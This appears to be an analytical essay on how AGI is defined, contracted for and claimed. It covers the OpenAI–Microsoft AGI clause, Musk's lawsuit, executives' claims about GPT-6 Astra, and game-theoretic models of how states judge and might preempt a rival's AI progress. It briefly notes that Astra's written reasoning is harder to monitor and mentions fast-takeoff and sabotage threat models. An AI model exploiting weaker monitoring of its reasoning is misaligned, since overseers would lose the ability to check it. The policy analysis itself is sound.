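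The companies next mentioned the clause on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors, including Amazon. In a joint statement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They did not say what the definition was or whether the $100 billion test still applied. If it did, they did not say whether the panel would assess AI systems or profit forecasts. The court exhibits that included the 2019 definition first appeared on 29 April, two days after the companies had changed the terms again.

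### Fixed dates instead of AGI

The amendment of 27 April 2026 substituted dates for the main conditions that depended on AGI. The table compares its published terms with those of October 2025.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including any AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Through 2030, or until verified AGI if sooner | Not mentioned |
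| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from OpenAI's models | Ended |
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares, panel verifies | Not mentioned |

OpenAI (2026) wrote that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone, "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026) read the phrase the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

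They are clearly right about the payments. They are also right about models and products, since Microsoft's licence has a fixed end date and is no longer exclusive. But the announcement did not cover research methods. If the October terms for these still apply, Microsoft would lose access to them if AGI were verified before the end of 2030, and the panel would still have a purpose. The companies said they wanted to simplify their partnership, which makes it more likely that they dropped this condition too, but they have not said so.

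OpenAI can no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI, but the total it owes is now capped and it can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence. In return, its income from OpenAI is easier to predict, and it no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Decoder reports that this share was 20 per cent.

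The immediate reason for the change was commercial and had little to do with AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its future investors would have wanted to know whether a fifth of its revenue would go to Microsoft. OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, so the end of the clause is not evidence that the companies tried to apply their definition and failed.

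The clause seems to have become more of a problem as AI improved. Reuters observes that giving up the rights to AGI was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. By early 2026 Altman was telling CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that ended when it arrived. A vague condition causes few problems while both sides expect it to be irrelevant for decades. Once they think it could take effect during the contract, they have to plan for a dispute about it, which is much harder than planning around a fixed date.

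OpenAI may nevertheless have put AGI into another contract. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information, says Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public. The companies were still negotiating at the time. GeekWire later found in the filings that a "Mandatory Funding Event" would require Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. The filings redact the term's definition, so outsiders cannot tell whether achieving AGI would count.

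If reaching AGI is a milestone that obliges Amazon to pay OpenAI $35 billion, a verified declaration in March 2026 would have triggered that payment and ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Altman's remark to CNBC does not rule out such a milestone, because reaching it would make Amazon pay sooner rather than stop the deal.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI, OpenAI will help it instead of competing with it. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. If AGI is as near as Altman says, the promise may soon apply, because a rival whose models are about as good as OpenAI's, as Anthropic's best was on Epoch AI's index, might well have that chance.

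OpenAI would still have several ways to avoid acting on the promise. It could argue that the rival was not careful enough about safety, did not share its values or was no closer to AGI than OpenAI. The Charter does not provide for an outside judge, and a rival has no contract with OpenAI to enforce in court. Because the details are to be settled case by case, the two companies would also have to negotiate them when OpenAI had the most to lose.

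Under the Microsoft agreement, OpenAI stood to save money by finding that its own system was AGI, but the Charter would require it to stop competing to build AGI if it found that a rival was close to building it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to apply a looser standard to its own systems than to its rivals'. Any developer that judges both its own progress and its rivals' could face the same temptation.

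### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk asked a court to decide the question instead. In February 2024 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in California, arguing that it had broken its founding promise to develop AGI for the public's benefit. He also asked the court to rule that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. He sought a similar ruling on Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing.

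Musk pointed out that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th percentile on a verbal reasoning test for graduate students, and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

This evidence was weak. The contract defined AGI as a system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. The researchers had also called GPT-4 incomplete, which gave the claim little support under a clause that treats a system as either AGI or not. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 27 points out of 100. Fletcher and Khan note that Musk nevertheless extended the claim to its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in a later filing.

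Musk had a stronger objection to the board that would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He alleged that Altman had hand-picked the new directors of 2023 with Microsoft's approval, and that they lacked the expertise to make the decision independently. The allegation came from a competitor, since Musk owns the AI company xAI. But there was a problem whoever the directors were, because the contract let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended, and Microsoft had gained a great deal of influence over OpenAI.

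In its response to the case, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". OpenAI was summarising its mission rather than proposing a legal test, but the phrase leaves out both autonomy and economically valuable work, so taken literally it would include a chess computer.

The trial did not settle whether GPT-4, or any other model, was AGI. It opened in a federal court in April 2026, and Musk soon acknowledged that he had no contract with OpenAI governing his donations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). By the closing arguments in May, the central question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The jurors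 could therefore decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises as a charity without deciding whether it had built AGI.

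## Executives who say AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same three days later. The AGI Society pointed out that neither specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft apparently no longer contained the AGI clause, so no panel had to check what they said.

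### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman explained his view most fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that in some ways "we're into the AGI era now". He expected AI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with Astra, the model before it or the one after, but he did not say which.

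The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman called it a detail whether a system stored memories inside the model or in written notes. He cared more about whether it "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", by learning from its users and adapting to their needs. As a definition, this is circular, because people disagree about what to expect from a real AI. Earlier in the interview, he had praised Turing for proposing a test to replace the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent.

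He was less guarded at the press briefing for the launch, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to Information Age, he also said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), he says AGI came in bits and pieces, though he had originally predicted one big moment.

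Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on the social network X on Sunday 6 September. He credited Astra, and noted that OpenAI had trained it on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune (2026) reports that he first posted a figure of 300,000, then deleted it. Unlike the number of chips, which can be counted, his claim that AGI had arrived came with nothing that anyone could check.

### A personal opinion reported as a company announcement

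OpenAI itself did not declare AGI. In its launch announcement, the company called Astra the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes an exchange in which a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that no contractual trigger remained, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

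Some outlets reported this accurately. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI but that its president personally thought it was. Others attributed the opinion to the company, at least in their headlines. Axios ran *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), although the article makes clear that Brockman was giving his own belief and leaving users to decide. Gizmodo's headline was *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. The Chinese news portal Sina, citing Business Insider, reported in *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代”* (2026) that OpenAI had announced reaching the industry's most sought-after milestone.

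The mistake is understandable because Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its press event. The ambiguity also helped OpenAI, which got the headlines without having to defend a declaration that AGI had arrived.

The launch announcement contains some evidence against singling out Astra as AGI. OpenAI's table of results includes the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61.2, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. Three of Anthropic's models scored higher than Astra, the best at 65.7, and Willison quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that a new Meta model also did. Astra led on many other tests, and one index is not enough to rank it. But anyone who thinks Astra is AGI because of its general ability would have trouble explaining why those four rivals are not.

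### Earlier claims and denials

Executives and researchers had been making and rejecting such claims for years. The table sets the main ones side by side.

| Speaker and date | Verdict | Definition given | Test cited | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023 | AGI is here | Generality | Models did things nobody had directly trained them to do | Agüera y Arcas is a Google executive |
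| Satya Nadella, 2025 | Claims of AGI are "senseless benchmark hacking" | None | World economic growth of 10 per cent | Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI |
| Sam Altman, August 2025 | Not yet | A system that can do people's jobs | None | OpenAI stood to gain if it declared AGI |
| Jensen Huang, March 2026 | AGI is here | None, but he said AI could run a $1 billion company | The popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw | Nvidia sells AI chips |
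| Greg Brockman, 3 September 2026 | "I do think we're there" | None | None, but he stressed Astra's use of computers | OpenAI sells Astra |
| Jensen Huang, 6 September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | None | None | OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips |
| Sam Altman, around September 2026 | "Sort of" here | None, as the term is "very poorly defined" | None | OpenAI sells Astra |

The clearest criteria in the table, generality and 10 per cent growth, lead to opposite conclusions about whether AGI has arrived. The claims from 2026 have no clear criterion.

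Altman's position has shifted several times. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called it a significant step towards AGI but said "many things" were still missing, according to Geek News Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5, Its New Flagship Model* (2025). Windows Central reports that he has also suggested AGI may already have "whooshed by". In early 2026 he told CNBC that it was a "near-term thing", and by September he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggesting that it had more or less arrived. Brockman's position changed faster. In April 2026 he still placed AGI in the future, saying of text-based models that "it is going to go to AGI", in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

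TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on a call with investors on 26 August, Huang dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone that AI had already passed for certain tasks. He said the important thing was that AI now did productive and profitable work, and that more computing power would bring more profit. Eleven days later he changed his emphasis and announced that AGI had arrived, which also gave customers a reason to buy chips.

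Shifting opinions may be sincere, since the models improved a great deal over this period. New releases also tend to revive the question. Goldman (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that people were already asking whether OpenAI had achieved AGI when it previewed o3 in December 2024.

### The case that they are right

Brockman's best argument is that AI can now use a computer much as a person does. Until recently, he told Stratechery, an AI could work with a program only through a connector written for it. Much software had no way to attach a connector, and connectors often exposed only some of a program's functions. An AI that can read a screen and operate a keyboard and mouse doesn't need one, so it can attempt almost any job that people do at a computer. OpenAI's examples for Astra include laying out a circuit board, building a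 3D city and filling in a draft tax return. For anyone who defines AGI by what a person can do at a desk, this is a real gain in generality. The gain in performance is less impressive, since Astra still fell well short of a perfect score on OpenAI's main test of computer use.

Agüera y Arcas makes the most developed argument that AGI is already here. Language models are trained only to predict the next word, but to do that well they have to absorb grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser notes that language and reasoning can be separated in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division. His argument supports the view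 that AGI is here, but not crediting Astra with it, because it implies that AGI arrived several years earlier with much weaker models.

Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" is also more modest than the headlines suggested. He was predicting where people draw the line, which a survey could check. If most people came to call such systems AGI, he would be right about how the word is used, even if specialists still disagreed. But the survey would do little to help a government find out what a system could do.

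These executives also know things that outsiders do not, so their judgement deserves some weight. Brockman had seen Astra at work inside OpenAI before the public could use it, and the company had a more capable model that it had not released.

### Objections from researchers

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester reports. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who claim AGI is here confuse high benchmark scores with the real-world flexibility that used to be central to the idea of AGI. Epoch AI's trials of office work support this argument, since the models made mistakes that their scores did not predict.

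Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, because the abilities of current models are so uneven. Such failures count against calling Astra AGI only under a definition that requires AI to match people at everything. An employer might not care about failures on tasks that never come up at work.

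Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, says in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet, or use vast computing power for the simplest query. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. But Bach then describes a system that has read far less than a person and learns and reasons much better than one, which is a superhuman standard. Goertzel sets a similarly high bar when he complains that Astra lacks a creative spark.

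Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's definitions. She finds "generally smarter than humans" too vague to measure, and says the Charter's standard of economic value leaves out ethical judgement, care and responsibility. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. That is a good answer to Huang, who made the claim and had to support it, but it shows only that the claim is unproven. Without a definition, nobody can prove the opposite either.

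### How a stake in the answer weakens a claim

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. Marcus made a similar point when he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have one, because Nvidia profits when people believe that more chips lead to more intelligence, but that incentive doesn't make him wrong.

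The interest matters because the dealer might call the car reliable anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. A listener who hears a claim should multiply the odds that it is true by

P(speaker makes the claim, if it is true) / P(speaker makes the claim, if it is false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is AGI, under some agreed definition. A disinterested examiner would announce AGI 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. The announcement is eight times as likely if the system is AGI, so it should raise the listener's confidence to 89 per cent. A seller might announce AGI 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false. That announcement is only about 1.4 times as likely if the system is AGI, so it should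 raise confidence to just 58 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the seller's claim counts slightly in favour of AGI as long as the seller is more likely to make it when it is true.

The example assumes an agreed definition. Without one, the listener cannot say what would make the claim false, and so cannot estimate either probability. Brockman's and Huang's statements are therefore weaker evidence than a seller's claim about something measurable.

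Denials deserve the same skepticism. Nadella dismissed claims of AGI when a declaration would have cost Microsoft money. Marcus has a public bet on how far AI will get by the end of 2027, and Goertzel belongs to an organisation with its own AGI ambitions. Statements against the speaker's interest are better evidence. For example, OpenAI admitted at the launch that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and a company trying to sell a model has little reason to invent such a flaw.

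OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft cannot explain why its executives changed what they said about AGI. In August 2025 the contract still gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, yet Altman said GPT-5 was still missing a lot. By September 2026, when Brockman said "we're there", the main payments no longer depended on AGI. Better models may explain the change. Such statements had also become safer, because Microsoft no longer had revenue at stake or a reason to challenge a loose remark. Siegler argues that declaring AGI now has no downside for OpenAI.

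OpenAI's Charter may give the company a small reason to declare that it has achieved AGI. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI got there first, and read literally, its promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI can no longer apply. OpenAI does not appear to have made this argument.

### What happened afterwards

The September claims seem to have had no contractual effect. Amazon's further $35 billion may have depended on AGI. If Brockman's answer at the briefing that no contractual trigger remained also covered Amazon, that payment either never depended on AGI or no longer did. But he may have been thinking only of Microsoft.

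The effect of Huang's statement on share prices is hard to isolate. The television commentator Jim Cramer thought Nvidia was benefiting from Astra's release. But Huang posted on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, so US investors could not trade on his words until Tuesday, when they had already known about Astra and its test results for five days. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also mentioned that OpenAI would soon bring 400,000 more Nvidia chips into use. Investors could have bought Nvidia shares on that news alone.

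The claims triggered no government procedure, because none existed. OpenAI had given Astra to the US government for review before releasing it, under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public. Brockman called this the "standard testing process" and declined to describe it. In the European Union, regulators' powers begin only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

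Unlike the AGI label, OpenAI's classification of Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity had consequences. Under the company's safety policy, the classification means that a model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore delayed the release, added safeguards and kept the most powerful hacking abilities from ordinary customers. The company both wrote the threshold and judged that Astra had met it, so the procedure was far from independent. But the threshold had a written description, tests and a set of actions to take once it was met, and AGI had none of these.

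Promises that AGI is coming may influence governments more than announcements that it has arrived. Hanna and Bender write that the prospect of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, the huge American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They do not show that politicians would have acted differently without that prospect, and ordinary commercial and industrial reasons might have been enough to motivate both.

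OpenAI does not seem to have turned Brockman's opinion into a formal declaration by early December. The company estimated that its agents still could not finish most research tasks lasting a few hours without help, which fits poorly with a claim that they match people at most mental work.

### What a rival state can learn from such claims

A foreign government reading Huang's post would face a harder version of the listener's problem. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and bind nobody. Such statements can be informative when both sides want the listener to know the truth, as when two drivers signal which way they are turning. Rivals usually lack that shared interest. A company or state without AGI might claim to have it to attract money or discourage competitors, while one that had it might keep quiet to avoid provoking an attack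 or a race. The foreign government could therefore learn little from either a claim or silence.

A statement is more informative when the speaker would lose a lot if it were false. OpenAI could name an outside examiner and a test in advance, and promise to refund its customers if Astra failed. A company that doubted its own model would be reluctant to do that. Brockman and Huang named no test, so no later result can prove them wrong, and they have little to lose beyond some credibility.

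Brockman gave a personal opinion that OpenAI did not adopt and the US government did not endorse, but Sina told its readers that OpenAI had announced a milestone. A foreign analyst would have to trace the words back to the briefing to find out that OpenAI had made no such declaration. For such an analyst, the most useful detail from the launch was probably OpenAI's claim that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its site in Texas, because outsiders have some chance of checking it.

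## Judging from outside how far a rival has got

A government that gives little weight to a rival's announcements must rely on what it can observe. It can count some of the chips, buildings and power lines that go into AI, but it wants to know what the rival can do with them. It also has no fixed point to measure progress against. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable".

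### What outsiders can see

| Sign | How outsiders can follow it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records, company statements | Whether the chips train new models or serve customers |
| Data centres and power | Satellite images, planning documents, grid connections | What is running inside |
| Staff | Job adverts, publications, moves between companies | What people work on once they stop publishing |
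| Released models | Direct testing | What the developer has held back |
| Algorithms | Published papers, openly available models | Unpublished methods |
| Internal use of AI | Figures the company chooses to publish | How much of its research AI already does |

A released model shows the minimum its developer can do. A foreign agency can pay for access and run its own tests, but the developer may have a better model internally, as OpenAI did when it released Astra. Chips limit how much computing a rival can do, but better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat trends in computing power as a robust sign of the resources available for training, and warn that those resources are necessary but not sufficient for ability.

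They also expect a new capability to exist inside the company that developed it before it shows up in products or economic statistics. The most important hidden sign is how far AI has automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track this, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would be far less reliable. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation and access to its internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would not have that cooperation.

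Visible activity can also make AI look more advanced than it is. In early 2026 a social network called Moltbook attracted wide attention because more than a million AI agents appeared to be using it. Security researchers then found that people were directing most of the activity.

### Why the visible signs can mislead

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's progress. In a false alarm, the United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud service. In a missed warning, American spies could fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model design. Arnold is criticising MAIM, a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but the four problems he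 identifies affect any policy that depends on watching a rival.

Chips, computing power and data centres may be poor proxies for progress. Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much, and they are much harder to see. The main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost considerably less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its chips would therefore have thought it was further behind than it was. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

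The world learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it, though, so it was not a secret breakthrough, and it gave China no decisive advantage. Comparisons of cost are also rough, since the price of a training run usually leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases. But a company that can surprise foreign governments with a model it is about to give away could presumably do the same with one it keeps.

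Progress may also be too fast for observers to keep up. Arnold's extreme case is a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Nothing so abrupt has happened, but slower progress has already been hard to track. Sarma and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates that autumn because annual publication was too slow. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies released major models and each briefly took the top positions on benchmarks, so an agency that had spent a month working out who was ahead would have had to start again.

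Arnold adds that the work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. China may find it easier to watch its rival, because American companies' security has been lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are probably harder to infiltrate, though outsiders can learn a good deal from the models that many of them publish.

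Finally, spying can cause a crisis. A spy who can find out how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal its methods too, and the rival cannot tell which the spy came for. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to understate its progress, so its rivals may distrust reassuring evidence even when it is true.

Arnold recommends watching more signs and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. More signs should help if analysts weigh them together, but not if any one of them is enough to trigger an alarm. If ten independent signs each appear 10 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Clear thresholds also require a clear, agreed definition of AGI, which does not exist.

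### Acting on a warning that is probably false

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is near a decisive capability, one that would give the rival lasting dominance. Its analysts watch for a warning sign, such as the rival's best researchers suddenly ceasing to publish. The sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where the rival is near and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

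In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be near in 50, and the sign would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 warnings would be real, so a government that sees the sign should think there is about a 30 per cent chance that the rival is near. Although the sign is eight times as likely to appear when the rival is near, most warnings are false because the rival is so rarely near.

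Whether to act depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is near, *C* the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless attack and the retaliation that follows, and *L* the cost of a missed warning. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because it is a mistake only if the rival is not near. Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to

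p > C / (C + L)

If missing a real threat is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the government should act whenever *p*, the probability that the rival's programme is dangerous, exceeds 10 per cent. At 30 per cent it should therefore act, even though the programme is probably harmless. A government following this rule could attack a harmless programme without having made any error in its reasoning.

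The more a government fears being second, the less evidence it needs before acting. If a missed warning does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting falls below 5 per cent, and the government would act before seeing any sign. Above about 86 times, it would act even after looking for the sign and not finding it. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, arguments from unequal harms can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They note that the harm from failing to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone, whereas the harm from excessive caution is spread out and easy to underweight.

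The rule is too simple, mostly in ways that favour acting. It assumes that action always works and does no harm when the alarm is real. If sabotage succeeds only a quarter of the time, it prevents only a quarter of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from 10 to 31 per cent, just enough to make the government wait. The threshold also depends on the type of action. An extra inquiry does little harm if the alarm is false, so a small chance of danger can justify it. A missile strike might start a war half as bad as losing the race, which would put the threshold at 33 per cent.

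Waiting can also bring more evidence. Suppose the government can check a second sign that is as reliable as the first and independent of it. If this sign appears too, the chance that the rival is near rises to 77 per cent. If it doesn't, as happens 69 per cent of the time, the chance falls below 9 per cent and the government should stand down. Checking the second sign would therefore usually prevent the attack. The speed of progress matters so much because a government that believes it has only days will not wait for that check.

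The 80 and 10 per cent figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Estimating them properly would require a record of rivals that did and did not come near a decisive capability, and no such record exists for AI. The warning would raise the chance to only 12 per cent if the false-alarm rate were 30 per cent instead of 10, and to 68 per cent if the rate were 2 per cent.

### One body of evidence, two decisions

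Two agencies in the same government can agree on all the evidence and on the downsides of each option and still give opposite advice. Suppose that after the warning, both assign the following probabilities.

| What the rival has | Probability | AGI for the first agency? | AGI for the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its released models | 70% | No | No |
| A system that does most desk work but needs people to direct research | 24% | Yes | No |
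| A system that develops its successors without people | 6% | Yes | Yes |

The government's policy is to act if the chance that the rival has AGI exceeds 10 per cent. The first agency, which defines AGI as a system that can do ordinary cognitive work, puts the chance at 30 per cent and recommends acting. The second, which requires that the system can automate research, puts it at 6 per cent and recommends waiting. More intelligence about the rival might not resolve the disagreement. If a spy proved that the rival's system could do ordinary cognitive work but could not automate research, the first agency would be certain that the rival had AGI and the second would be certain that it did not.

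Policy could depend on estimates of how much harm each kind of system would do if left alone. Those estimates would not be easy to make, but they would concern the rival's system, and nobody would need to decide what counts as AGI.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants discussed a national crisis involving advanced AI with a simulated National Security Advisor. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

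### Preventive war when progress is hidden

Political scientists have studied the same choice as a problem of preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can gain a large, rapid increase in military power through deliberate investment rather than economic growth. If rivals can observe the decision perfectly, there is peace, because the state knows that investing would provoke an attack and doesn't invest. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it has invested.

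AI lies between these cases. Rivals can see much of the investment, but a data centre built for customers may look the same as one built to gain military dominance. The peaceful outcome also depends on the state being able to show that it is not investing. A country will not stop building data centres that its economy needs just because a rival might misread them, so the construction reveals little about the country's intentions.

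Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how nuclear proliferation unfolds over time. One state can work on a nuclear weapon while another monitors it with imperfect information, and chance determines when the programme advances and when the other state finds out. Unless the two make a deal, the monitoring state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Surprise acquisitions, crises and mistaken wars result from bad luck and imperfect information, even though both states act rationally. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain most of what happened historically between such pairs of states.

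This strategy requires the watcher to know what "imminent" means. The model also has a clear end. Once the weapon exists, the two states always reach a bargain without war, as Bas and Coe prove in an appendix. Neither condition holds for AGI. A watcher may attack years too early because it thinks AGI is imminent, and it may keep considering an attack because no event shows that it is too late.

Better monitoring does not always help, even for nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe conclude that policies meant to reduce proliferation by improving monitoring or delaying programmes may encourage it instead. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds sabotage to the measures that can backfire this way. One plausible reason is that a state confident of spotting a rival's last step can tolerate the earlier ones, which makes starting a programme safer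 for the rival.

Uncertainty does not always make war more likely. Many models of war assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that must estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. It finds that war remains possible, but that the older models predict too much of it. A government unsure whether its rival's AI will ever be decisive has a weaker reason to attack than one that is certain it will be.

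### A race in which disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, considers a state that could deploy its own AGI before a rival does. The model has two identical players. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, has a safe AGI worth *V*. The other player gets a share *S* of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AGI is not safe, both players suffer the same ruin, at a cost of *D* each. The payoffs are

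Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large the disaster might be.

Suppose that deploying AGI lowers a player's payoff by 10, ruin lowers each player's payoff by 100, and a deployed system is equally likely to be safe or ruinous. If it is safe, the first player to deploy gets all of AGI's value. If that value is 60, deploying first has an expected payoff of −30, and coming second has one of −50. Each player therefore rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 20 to 120. If ruin lowers each payoff by 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020,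 so a worse disaster makes it wider.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. If both hold back, each gets zero, which is better than −30. Tan acknowledges that an earlier RAND study, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the potential disaster is bad enough, but replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once the race is under way a player has to expect the rival to continue.

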